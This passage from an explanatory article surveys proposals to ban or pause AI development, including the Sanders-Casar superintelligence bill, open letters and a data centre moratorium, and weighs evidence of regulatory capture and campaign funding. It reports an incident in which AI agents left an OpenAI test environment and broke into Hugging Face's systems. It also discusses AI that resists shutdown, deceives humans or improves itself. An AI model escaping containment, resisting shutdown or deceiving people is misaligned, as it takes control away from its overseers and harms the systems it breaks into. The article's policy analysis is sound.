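# Calls to ban AI development: whose interests they serve and who sets the terms of regulation

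## What would a ban on AI development prohibit?

Calls to ban AI development are proposals to forbid building some or all advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, permanently or until certain conditions hold. Scientists, campaign groups and politicians have made such calls since 2023, first in open letters and more recently in bills before the United States Congress. Chip makers, investors, developers of freely downloadable models and the White House oppose them, while the leading AI companies ask for a slowdown that they would all join.

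People in this debate use "ban" to mean very different things. One bill would send people to prison for building a certain kind of AI system. Another would stop the construction of buildings without prohibiting any AI system.

### The systems at issue

Most of the proposals concern general-purpose models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. To train one, a developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through a program that adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts the data well. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough hardware can run the model. "Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a rule written for frontier systems covers different systems every year unless its drafters fix a threshold.

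A closed model stays on its developer's computers and customers use it over the internet, so the developer can alter it, monitor its use or switch it off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them, and nobody can recall the copies. A halt to training affects both kinds alike. A rule limiting what finished models can do affects them differently, because the owner of a closed model can withdraw it within hours, while copies of an open-weight model may be on thousands of private machines.

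### Bans, pauses, pacing and targeted rules

A blanket ban forbids the development of a whole class of AI systems, regardless of their intended use. A conditional prohibition is a blanket ban that ends once stated conditions are met, such as scientific agreement that the technology is safe. A moratorium or pause halts an activity for a set time or until rules exist. In practice, a pause and a conditional prohibition can look the same for years, and they differ mainly in how hard the conditions are to meet. Pacing, which several leading companies favour, means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities across the industry without stopping it.

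Targeted regulation deals with a particular use, harm or dangerous capability, and it can include bans. A ban on open-weight release would prohibit publishing a model's weights, but a company could still train a model of any power and sell access to it. A ban on one use, such as a law against firing employees based solely on a model's output, would bind the employer rather than the developer, and the model would remain legal. Neither is a ban on development, though people on both sides of the argument sometimes speak as if it were.

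### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most sweeping and most recent proposal would ban artificial superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced it on 3 September 2026, citing an incident that July as a reason to act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand AI agents, programs in which a model acts on a computer by itself, left an OpenAI test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

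The sponsors introduced the bill, now S. 5493 in the Senate, on 23 September. It has not passed, and the Associated Press, in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), gave it little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

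The bill's central provision is a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence, the only blanket ban in the strict sense among the proposals described here. What it covers depends on the definition of superintelligence, which the sponsors appear to have changed within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar issued on 3 September, defined it as AI able to "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in a wide variety of fields, and included any system that someone could easily modify to that level. Read literally, this nearly describes products already on sale, which match many people at programming, translation and exam questions. The bill's text is narrower. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, a system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks to qualify, so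 matching people would no longer be enough. Both versions also cover a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The summary gave "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as an example, though that falls well short of disempowering humanity.

Neither wording specifies whose performance a system must exceed. Superintelligence would arrive at different dates depending on whether the comparison is with an average adult, a leading specialist or a well-run team of specialists. It is also unclear how to count "domains", or whether a system that outdoes everyone at written work but fails at running a warehouse would qualify.

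The bill's reach below superintelligence is a bigger problem. On 3 September the senator's office said the bill would outlaw systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". But the summary of the same date listed that ability among those that developers would have to remove under the supervision of a new federal agency. Under the first description the system is illegal, while under the second the developer may keep it once it is repaired. Resisting shutdown also doesn't require great intelligence. An ordinary computer worm can do this by reinstalling itself after deletion, and an AI agent of modest ability might too if it has broad access to its own machine.

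The introduced bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the definition, any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and reports that the bill lists six. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and self-modification.

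Reason is a libertarian magazine and its article attacks the bill, but its argument from the text is good. The sponsors themselves wrote in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If so, their bill outlaws today's models. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs. He is right that the bill would spare some AI, since a program that reads X-rays has none of the listed traits. A general-purpose assistant is harder to exempt. Any model that can write a convincing false sentence has some capacity to deceive, and a court would have to decide whether having that capacity amounts to "displaying" the trait. Read literally, the word "possess" would also cover a person who had merely downloaded an open-weight model.

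The bill would also pause work on systems whose training uses 10²⁵ or more arithmetic operations, Stan reports. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Companies would then need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. The length of the pause therefore depends on how fast Congress funds a cabinet department and how fast that department hires, and nobody can predict when either will be done.

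The bill's pause applies only to a class of AI systems, though that class includes the ones most people have heard of. Some of the alarm about the bill misdescribed this limit. *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a widely viewed post from the day of the announcement, which said that all AI development in the United States would stop.

Individuals face up to 20 years in prison for violations, which the sponsors liken to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Their September summary also includes a "corporate death penalty", which usually means the forced dissolution of a company. Reason notes that criminal liability extends to reckless violations. In criminal law, recklessness generally means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, so a developer who suspected that a model might acquire a listed trait, and trained it anyway,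 could be liable without intending that result. This matters because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, wants an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary. But he opposes the bill because its ban is permanent and because the United States would impose it alone. The sponsors answer the second objection by requiring the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but the domestic ban would take effect without them.

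### The pause letter of March 2023

Three and a half years earlier, the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* had called for a much shorter pause with a much lower capability threshold. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 1,000 business leaders, scientists and researchers signed it. Sanders later quoted the letter in the findings of another bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

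The pause had to be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments were to "step in and institute a moratorium". Existing models, including GPT-4, could stay in use. The passage Sanders quoted includes no penalty and no way to measure whether a model is "more powerful".

The laboratories did not pause, and models well beyond GPT-4 are now everyday products. The letter's GPT-4 threshold was at the very edge of the technology in March 2023, but if Congress adopted it today, it would cover the routine work of many developers. Any fixed threshold, including the 10²⁵ operations in the Sanders bill, will cover more routine work as the technology advances.

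### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, launched a shorter text in October 2025. Hardin (2026) gives it in full in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Its single sentence calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", not to be lifted until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build such a system safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in".

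The institute defines superintelligence as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". This is a higher bar than the Sanders bill sets, because a system has to beat the best person at a task, not just people in general. Work on AI tools for specific problems in health, energy or education could continue. The statement names no government or company that should act, and it sets no penalty.

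Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, says that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures. That description fits the first condition, broad scientific consensus, better than the second, public buy-in, which would let the public veto a system that every scientist thought safe. The statement also does not specify how large a majority of scientists makes a broad consensus, or whether an opinion poll, a referendum or a legislative vote would show public buy-in. On the text alone, it is reasonable to read the statement as something like a licensing rule if one thinks the conditions are achievable, or as a ban if one does not.

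A ban based only on what a system can do also has a practical weakness, because developers cannot be sure before training whether their next model will exceed the limit. They can estimate the number of training operations in advance, which is presumably why Sanders and Casar use that measure for their pause. But the number of operations is a poor guide to danger, because a more efficient method can produce a more capable model with less computing.

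### The data centre moratorium

Sanders's earlier bill, S. 4214, targets data centers rather than AI models. He introduced it on 25 March 2026, amid growing local opposition to data center projects, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, was to introduce a companion bill in the House, according to a news report that Sanders's office reposted. Like S. 5493, S. 4214 remains a proposal.

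The U.S. Senate bill would stop the construction of new AI data centres and the upgrading of existing ones. A site counts if it exceeds 20 megawatts and has equipment typical of AI computing, either very high power to each server rack or liquid cooling. A site of any size also counts if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. Companies could still train and sell models of any capability using their existing centres. The bill would limit development indirectly, by stopping growth in the U.S. supply of computing except where companies found ways to get more out of existing sites.

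To end the moratorium Congress would have to pass one or more laws that do all of the following:

- require federal review and approval of AI products before release;
- prevent job displacement and share the industry's wealth with the public;
- keep new data centres from raising electricity bills or worsening climate change;
- let affected communities approve or reject each project;
- rule out government subsidies and secure union jobs with strong labour standards.

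One of those laws would also have to state expressly that the moratorium is over. This is formally a pause, but its conditions make it more demanding than the Statement on Superintelligence, because it requires Congress to settle much of American economic policy on AI before construction can begin.

The bill specifies no fine or prison term, but the Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, carry out inspections and make future permits depend on compliance. A separate provision would forbid exporting chips and other computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws.

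### Rules for a single capability

Other members of Congress responded to the summer's events with a bill that would not halt AI development. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban. According to Common Dreams, it would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, to publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents safely.

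The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, from Reps. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, covers the first trait on the Sanders list, AI that carries out AI research. According to Whitesides's office, in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the bill would monitor how capable frontier systems are becoming at this work, which the Sanders bill would criminalize.

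Narayanan, a computer scientist who is sceptical of predictions of sudden superintelligence, takes a position between the two. He argues that handing individual research tasks to AI still leaves people working between tasks, where they can see what is happening and intervene. He expects this to hold even if AI does every task that anyone can specify. He thinks human control could fail in a closed loop, where AI builds its own successor without people in between, and he calls this "a much more important and tractable target for regulation" than superintelligence or computing thresholds. A rule aimed at closed loops would leave most current AI-assisted research legal. The precursor clause in S. 5493 might not, because it covers systems that greatly accelerate research, however many people supervise the work.

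Casar has moved some way in this direction. In November he called for a "skinny bill" in the next Congress against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI, and suggested that Republicans might support it. Its drafters would need to define the term, which S. 5493 uses once but, as Reason points out, never defines.

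## How can we tell whether a policy position serves an interest?

Each of these proposals would cost some people money and earn or save it for others, and supporters and opponents of a ban accuse each other of arguing for profit. Both sides fear regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or part of it, rather than the public. Economists have explained why an industry might want regulation and how it gets the kind it wants, but capture is much harder to prove in a particular case than to allege.

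### Why an industry might want regulation

The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. Governments have a legal power to compel people that companies lack, so an industry with political influence will try to use that power. Stigler listed four things it might ask for: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products (such as suppressing margarine to help butter producers), and price-fixing.

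Control over which firms can enter the market matters most for AI. An industry often prefers this to a cash subsidy because it keeps the gain with existing companies, while a subsidy would attract new firms to share it. Stigler's example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency that then regulated American airlines. It had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

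He also tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-haul freight to the roads. He expected states to allow heavier trucks where many farmers owned them, where railway journeys were longer and so faced less competition from trucks, and where roads were good. The data fitted his predictions, and these three factors explained about half the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck serving a single railway station to carry 14,000 pounds, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

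According to ProMarket (2021), a University of Chicago publication on competition and regulation, Stigler took his explanation of why voters put up with this from the economist Mancur Olson, author of *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Everyone in a group benefits from successful lobbying, including members who did nothing to help, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. A few companies with a lot at stake can overcome this temptation more easily than millions of consumers with a little at stake each. Stigler put the cost of oil import quotas to Americans at $5 billion or more a year. The population was just over 200 million, so that is about $25 each, too little to make lobbying worthwhile for anyone. By his figures, the oil industry's gain was equivalent to $2.5 billion in cash.

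But the biggest companies do not always win. The same quotas let the smallest refineries import 11.4% of the oil they processed each day and the largest only 3.8%, because small firms had more influence in politics than in the market. Stigler's evidence also did not fully support his thesis. He admitted that his results on occupational licensing were "not robust", and a fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses, citing his use of "as a rule" to describe regulation.

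### Rules that cost rivals more

A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule also raises its rivals' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until its competitors give up. Raising rivals' costs doesn't require selling at a loss, and it is profitable even if the rivals survive, because they produce less and the dominant firm can raise its price or take more of the market.

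In their model, the strategy is profitable if it raises the price the dominant firm can charge for its current output by more than it raises that firm's average cost. Suppose a rule adds $1 to the dominant firm's cost per unit and $3 to its rivals', and the market price rises by $2 as the rivals cut back. The dominant firm then makes $1 more on each unit, the rivals make $1 less, and customers pay $2 more. If customers refused to pay more, the price could not rise and the dominant firm would make less too.

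Salop and Scheffman list product standards and government regulation among the tools a firm might use against rivals, and note that a mandatory standard may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm. Requiring a safety test that a leading AI developer already runs would cost that developer little, whether or not the test is good.

Suppose complying with a rule costs every AI developer $20 million a year, regardless of size. The table shows that cost as a share of revenue for three imaginary firms, first with no exemption and then with an exemption for firms earning less than $500 million.

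| Annual revenue | No exemption | Exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 20% | 0% |
| $500 million | 4% | 4% |
| $10 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Without the exemption, the burden on the smallest firm is a hundred times as heavy as on the largest. With it, the smallest firm pays nothing and the largest pays 0.2%. The heaviest burden then falls on a company that has just reached $500 million, so the largest firm keeps an advantage over that competitor. A critic who says that a rule "crushes start-ups" therefore has to check who is exempt. In practice, part of the cost would grow with the number of models a company has to test, which would narrow the gap.

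The $20 million is a fixed cost, so it does not make the next customer more expensive to serve. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory dealt mainly with variable costs, which rise with output. A fixed cost affects competition mainly by determining which firms can afford to enter or stay in the market.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) warns that as a fixed threshold for regulation covers more models, it will also apply to smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Ball would regulate frontier companies instead of individual models.

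A rule that burdens small firms more than large ones may still do more good than harm, though the loss of competition is one of the harms to weigh. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples of rules with uneven burdens, both from the economist Sam Peltzman: the requirement that drug makers prove new drugs safe and effective, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010. Large firms could afford both more easily, and many small banks closed after Dodd-Frank.

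### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle joined a federal council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. He found that industry representatives did not always oppose expensive rules and occasionally feared he would succeed in removing them. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle explained this with the American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they shut down legal competitors for a day. The two groups did not need to meet or approve of each other. The Baptists gave the laws a respectable public reason, and regulators liked them because they were easy to administer.

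R Street, a think tank that favours limited government, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The comparison may help explain why a rule gets enough support to pass, but it cannot show whether the rule is wise. Bootleggers' profits have no bearing on whether alcohol does harm. The pattern can appear on either side of the AI debate, since a company that sells chips and a volunteer who believes in free software may oppose the same restriction for different reasons. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle later called his theory "perhaps novel but crude".

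### What would prove capture

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss think that people diagnose capture far too readily. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask anyone who alleges it to do three things:

- identify the public interest at stake, in terms that evidence or argument could show to be mistaken;
- show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's;
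- show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

A benefit to the industry is not enough to show that a rule was meant to serve it, because the benefit could result from coincidence, a mistake or a good rule that happens to help. This contradicts Stigler, who thought researchers should deduce a law's purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's objection that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners is almost certain to find some.

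Two recent models of the AI industry support the objection. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) considers one company that develops a general AI model and another that adapts it for a particular field. Some rules increased safety and left both companies better off, but badly designed minimum requirements reduced safety because the developer relied on the other company to do the work. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), companies that decide separately how much to spend on safety do not spend the amount that would be best for the industry as a whole, and regulation can raise or lower the industry's profits. A company that asks the government to bind its competitors as well may therefore be describing a real problem. Because these are mathematical models, they show that a rule can benefit both companies and the public,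 not that any actual bill would.

A motive is not enough to show that a policy serves an interest either. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railways' federal regulator. He predicted that the commission would come to share the railways' views. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as proof of regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it proves only that one interested observer expected capture, because it doesn't record what the commission did.

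Their standard is demanding, and they admit that it may miss real cases. Even the Civil Aeronautics Board, which they consider perhaps the closest American example, does not meet the last requirement. The standard is even harder to apply to a ban on AI. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that the laws Congress has passed can serve as one measure of the public interest, but Congress has passed none on superintelligence. S. 5493 is still a bill and has not shifted policy, so anyone alleging capture could show at most an attempt.

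Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if special interests have made a rule worse but the public is still better off with it than without it, and strong if the public would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one. Proof of weak capture supports repairing the rule, but justifying repeal would require further evidence.

### Is AI especially prone to capture?

*AI safety and regulatory capture* (Metcalf, 2025) argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for regulatory capture because the technology is complex, the stakes are high and a few large firms hold most of the power. An agency that cannot test a frontier model without its developer's help will learn about the model largely from that developer. Capture can happen without bribery, and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) notes that it often works through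 gaps in expertise, officials who move between government and industry, and the power to set the agenda. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) adds that a new industry becomes an interest group as it grows. If so, lawmakers who wait until they understand AI better may face a much stronger lobby.

An industry can capture policy by weakening rules or preventing them, which Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive capture". Its possible forms, they write, include feeble enforcement and federal pre-emption, in which national rules override state ones. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, federal banking regulators exempted the institutions they supervised from state mortgage laws. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) treats the danger of capture as a reason to write few new rules for AI and rely on general law, such as liability for harm and contract law, but this conclusion does not follow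 from the danger alone.

They also suspect that firms find it easier to unite behind weaker rules, which save all of them money, than behind entry barriers, which hurt some of them. AI developers who disagree about licensing might still agree on having no licence at all, so opposing a ban is no more disinterested than supporting one. Weak rules do not prove capture, however, since voters may have wanted them. An allegation of corrosive capture has to meet the same standard of evidence.

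News coverage offers some evidence of industry influence on AI rules. AIAL's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 instances in 100 articles about the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and three international AI summits. The count measures how often journalists reported conduct that fits a pattern. It does not establish that a company changed the outcome in each instance, and one would expect articles about major negotiations to mention lobbying.

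### An interest does not refute an argument

A company that would profit from a ban could still be right that superintelligence could escape human control. If the company gives reasons that can be checked, others should check them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar point in a comment on the online post *AI regulation is unsafe*. He objected that the post did not engage with the arguments for regulating AI's most extreme risks, and said that people who make those arguments already know that regulation can be captured.

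A speaker's interest matters as evidence when outsiders cannot check the claim. A developer may say that an unreleased model is too dangerous to publish, or that a rule would bankrupt it, while keeping the model and the accounts private. How much outsiders should trust such a claim depends on whether the developer would still make it if it were false. Suppose a listener thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. If a speaker would make the claim 90% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false, hearing it should raise the listener's confidence to 90%. If an interested speaker would make it 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false, confidence should rise only to 60%. The speaker's interest makes the statement less informative, but it gives no reason to believe the opposite.

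A speaker's demands changing with their market position is also evidence that the demands serve an interest. A company that favours open release while it is behind and restrictions once it leads gives outsiders reason to doubt its stated principles. That doubt is weaker if the facts also changed. AI models have become much more capable since 2023, and someone may have changed their mind for that reason just as their business grew. It helps to ask whether people with no such business changed their minds at the same time.

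### Four questions to ask of any position

These tests apply equally to companies, campaigners, investors and officials. Carpenter and Moss note that labour unions and activists can also bend regulation towards their own ends. An interest may be a salary, a grant or a reputation as well as a profit.

1. Who gains under the rule? The answer depends on exemptions and thresholds as well as on the rule's stated purpose, and "nobody gains" is rarely true. A gain is a reason to look for intent and action, and does not establish either.

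2. Did the position precede the interest? Someone who called for limits on AI before having anything to gain from them probably did not invent the concern for money. The order is not conclusive, because people also build companies and careers around what they already believe, and may then find it costly to change their minds.

3. Does the speaker accept rules that cost them? The cost has to be real, and it has to be large compared with what competitors pay. In the example above, a firm that gives up 0.2% of its revenue while a rival gives up 20% has sacrificed very little. Endorsing a bill that has almost no chance of passing is cheaper still.

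4. Do people without the interest agree? If they do, and reached their view independently, the argument no longer depends on trusting the speaker. Agreement from firms that the rule would hurt is useful too. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* observed in 2023 that even challengers to the biggest AI companies were asking the government to intervene, which is hard to explain as a plot against challengers, although some of them may have hoped to become incumbents themselves.

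## Who campaigns for a ban, and what do they stand to gain?

Four non-profit organisations lead the campaign for a ban: the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ControlAI and PauseAI. None of them sells AI products, so a ban would not bring them customers. But they depend on donors, and some of the largest donors have invested in AI companies.

### The organisations and their money

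FLI, the biggest of the four, organised both the 2023 pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence. Its demands have since become more detailed. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), the institute's president, called on every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, to make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and to shut out companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. He also wants a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement. Only the halt is a ban, but to get a licence a company would have to guarantee that its system was safe and controllable, and Aguirre says the companies have already lost control of their products.

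The Future of Life Institute has more than 35 full-time staff and spent $46.2 million in 2025. It gave $26.7 million of this to other charities and spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications, more than it spent on payroll. According to the institute's *Finances*, it has received over 1,800 donations since its early days and tries to diversify its funding. But its audited *Financial Statements* show that one donor supplied 99% of revenue in 2025. That donor can only be the Lightcone Foundation, a related non-profit, which gave $45.2 million, while all other donors together gave less than $37,000.

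The Future of Life Institute (FLI) paid out $372.7 million in grants in 2022. Its money probably comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, since FLI calls him its largest donor "by far" and says that part of his 2021 gift serves as an endowment. It also says he has no role in its decisions. FLI's executive director sits on Lightcone's board.

MIRI is older and makes stronger demands. According to MIRI (2025), from 2000 until about 2022 it mainly did technical research on how to build smarter-than-human AI without catastrophe. It then began warning of the danger. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) sets out MIRI's demand for a global treaty that would ban large training runs, restrict research and create an international body to monitor compliance. MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, did not sign the 2023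 pause letter because, he wrote in TIME, it was "asking for too little".

MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, similar to recent years. Its first fundraiser in six years aimed for $6 million and raised $3.4 million. Of that, $1.6 million came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn donates. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) then reported a $10 million gift from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

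ControlAI seeks an international prohibition on superintelligence, mainly by briefing legislators. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, compares their method to a sales funnel, in which staff explain the risk of extinction to a lawmaker, ask for public support and count the results. With fewer than 15 people in 2025, ControlAI persuaded more than 110 British lawmakers, about half of those it briefed, to endorse a statement calling for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". The statement does not mention a ban, so the figure overstates support for ControlAI's own demand. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers have since asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence. The government said this was not the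 right approach.

ControlAI's funding is harder to trace. In the United States it is a 501(c)(4), a non-profit that does not have to name its donors publicly. Its entry in Germany's Bundestag lobby register (2026) lists one donor for 2025, Secure Future Research, which gave between €110,001 and €120,000. That would pay one or two people, so most of the budget must have come from elsewhere. ControlAI has 180,000 email subscribers, and 30,000 supporters have contacted their lawmakers.

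PauseAI has more than 1,000 members and has held over 15 protests in seven countries, by its own count. Its international arm is a Dutch foundation with an unpaid board, funded by donations, grants and merchandise sales, according to PauseAI's *Legal Information*. A separate American group, PauseAI US, had revenue of $288,319 in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *PauseAI*, citing a tax filing. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* shows that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) spent $17.4 million that year, about sixty times as much. FLI's *PauseAI US* (2026) records a $200,000 grant to the American group to spread the view that developers should not build powerful AI before anyone can make it safe.

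### A delay until 2040

The AI Futures Project, a research non-profit known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, proposes a slowdown instead of a ban. In July 2026 it published a plan, described in Axios' *First look*, to delay superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen are among the plan's six authors. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify, and companies in several countries would keep advancing, but slowly. Developers would disclose everything except their models' weights so that outsiders could check their work.

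The plan is based on the view that people cannot prevent superintelligence altogether. It is meant to give them more time to deal with loss of control, mass unemployment and the concentration of power in a few companies and countries. Existing developers could stay in business and keep working towards superintelligence, whereas MIRI's treaty would forbid that work.

### The argument for a prohibition

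In June 2026, Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, set out the full case for a ban in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. In September, Miotti urged governments in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* not to wait for "another warning shot".

Miotti starts from the companies' stated aims. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calls the company "a superintelligence research company" and has repeatedly called superhuman machine intelligence the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Unlike a nuclear weapon, which does nothing until a person decides to use it, a superintelligent system would pursue objectives of its own and could overpower a country's security forces. Engineers train such systems on data rather than writing them line by line, and cannot fully explain the result. Miotti quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief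 executive, who estimates that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models.

Some researchers hope to solve the problem through alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Miotti replies that AI capabilities are advancing much faster than this research. He argues that even if one company found a solution, only governments acting together could stop another from building a dangerous system without it.

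Miotti argues that a ban could be enforced. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds, and most of the leading designs come from Nvidia. The largest data centres use as much power as small cities, and satellite images show their construction. Participating countries could use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against anyone who tried to build superintelligence. But better algorithms and smaller chips may make a secret project possible within a few years, so Miotti wants a treaty soon.

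This argument is serious if one accepts its first premise, that nobody will learn to control superintelligence in time. It is weaker on whether governments would cooperate. Miotti says no country has an interest in building something that could destroy it, but a government might disagree if it believed it could control the system or that a rival was about to finish one. ControlAI partly recognises this, since it aims to convince governments of the danger before any treaty.

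Enforcement would also have to be better than in Miotti's nuclear example. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but several have acquired them despite efforts to stop their spread. If a single superintelligence could kill everyone, a ban would have to prevent every such failure. Satellites can show that a data centre exists but not what its computers are doing, and Scher acknowledges that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. ControlAI puts its chance of winning a ban at about 10% with $50 million a year and 30% with $500 million, and admits that these figures are mostly gut feeling.

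### Who signed in October 2025

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, said more than 50,000 people signed the Statement on Superintelligence and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The signatories include five Nobel laureates. The names in the table come mainly from Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

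| Group | Signatories |
|---|---|
| AI scientists | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell |
| Former security officials | Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser; Mike Mullen, former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Faith leaders | Paolo Benanti, the Pope's AI adviser; Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and early Trump supporter |
| Conservative commentators | Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck |
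| Business | Steve Wozniak, co-founder of Apple; Richard Branson |
| Arts and public life | Stephen Fry, Prince Harry, Meghan Markle |

No head of a leading AI company signed the 2025 text, which proposes prohibiting what some of them are trying to build. Several had signed a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but it contained no call for them to stop anything. Anthropic said in 2023 that its policy was not to sign petitions, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally signed the extinction statement a few weeks later.

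The statement's brevity helped it attract so many different people. Dean Ball, who favours regulating frontier companies in other ways, objected that it gave no details of how a prohibition would work. The writer Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus can motivate others to work out the details. Both are right, but signing a single sentence is weak evidence that someone would support any particular bill.

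### Left and right

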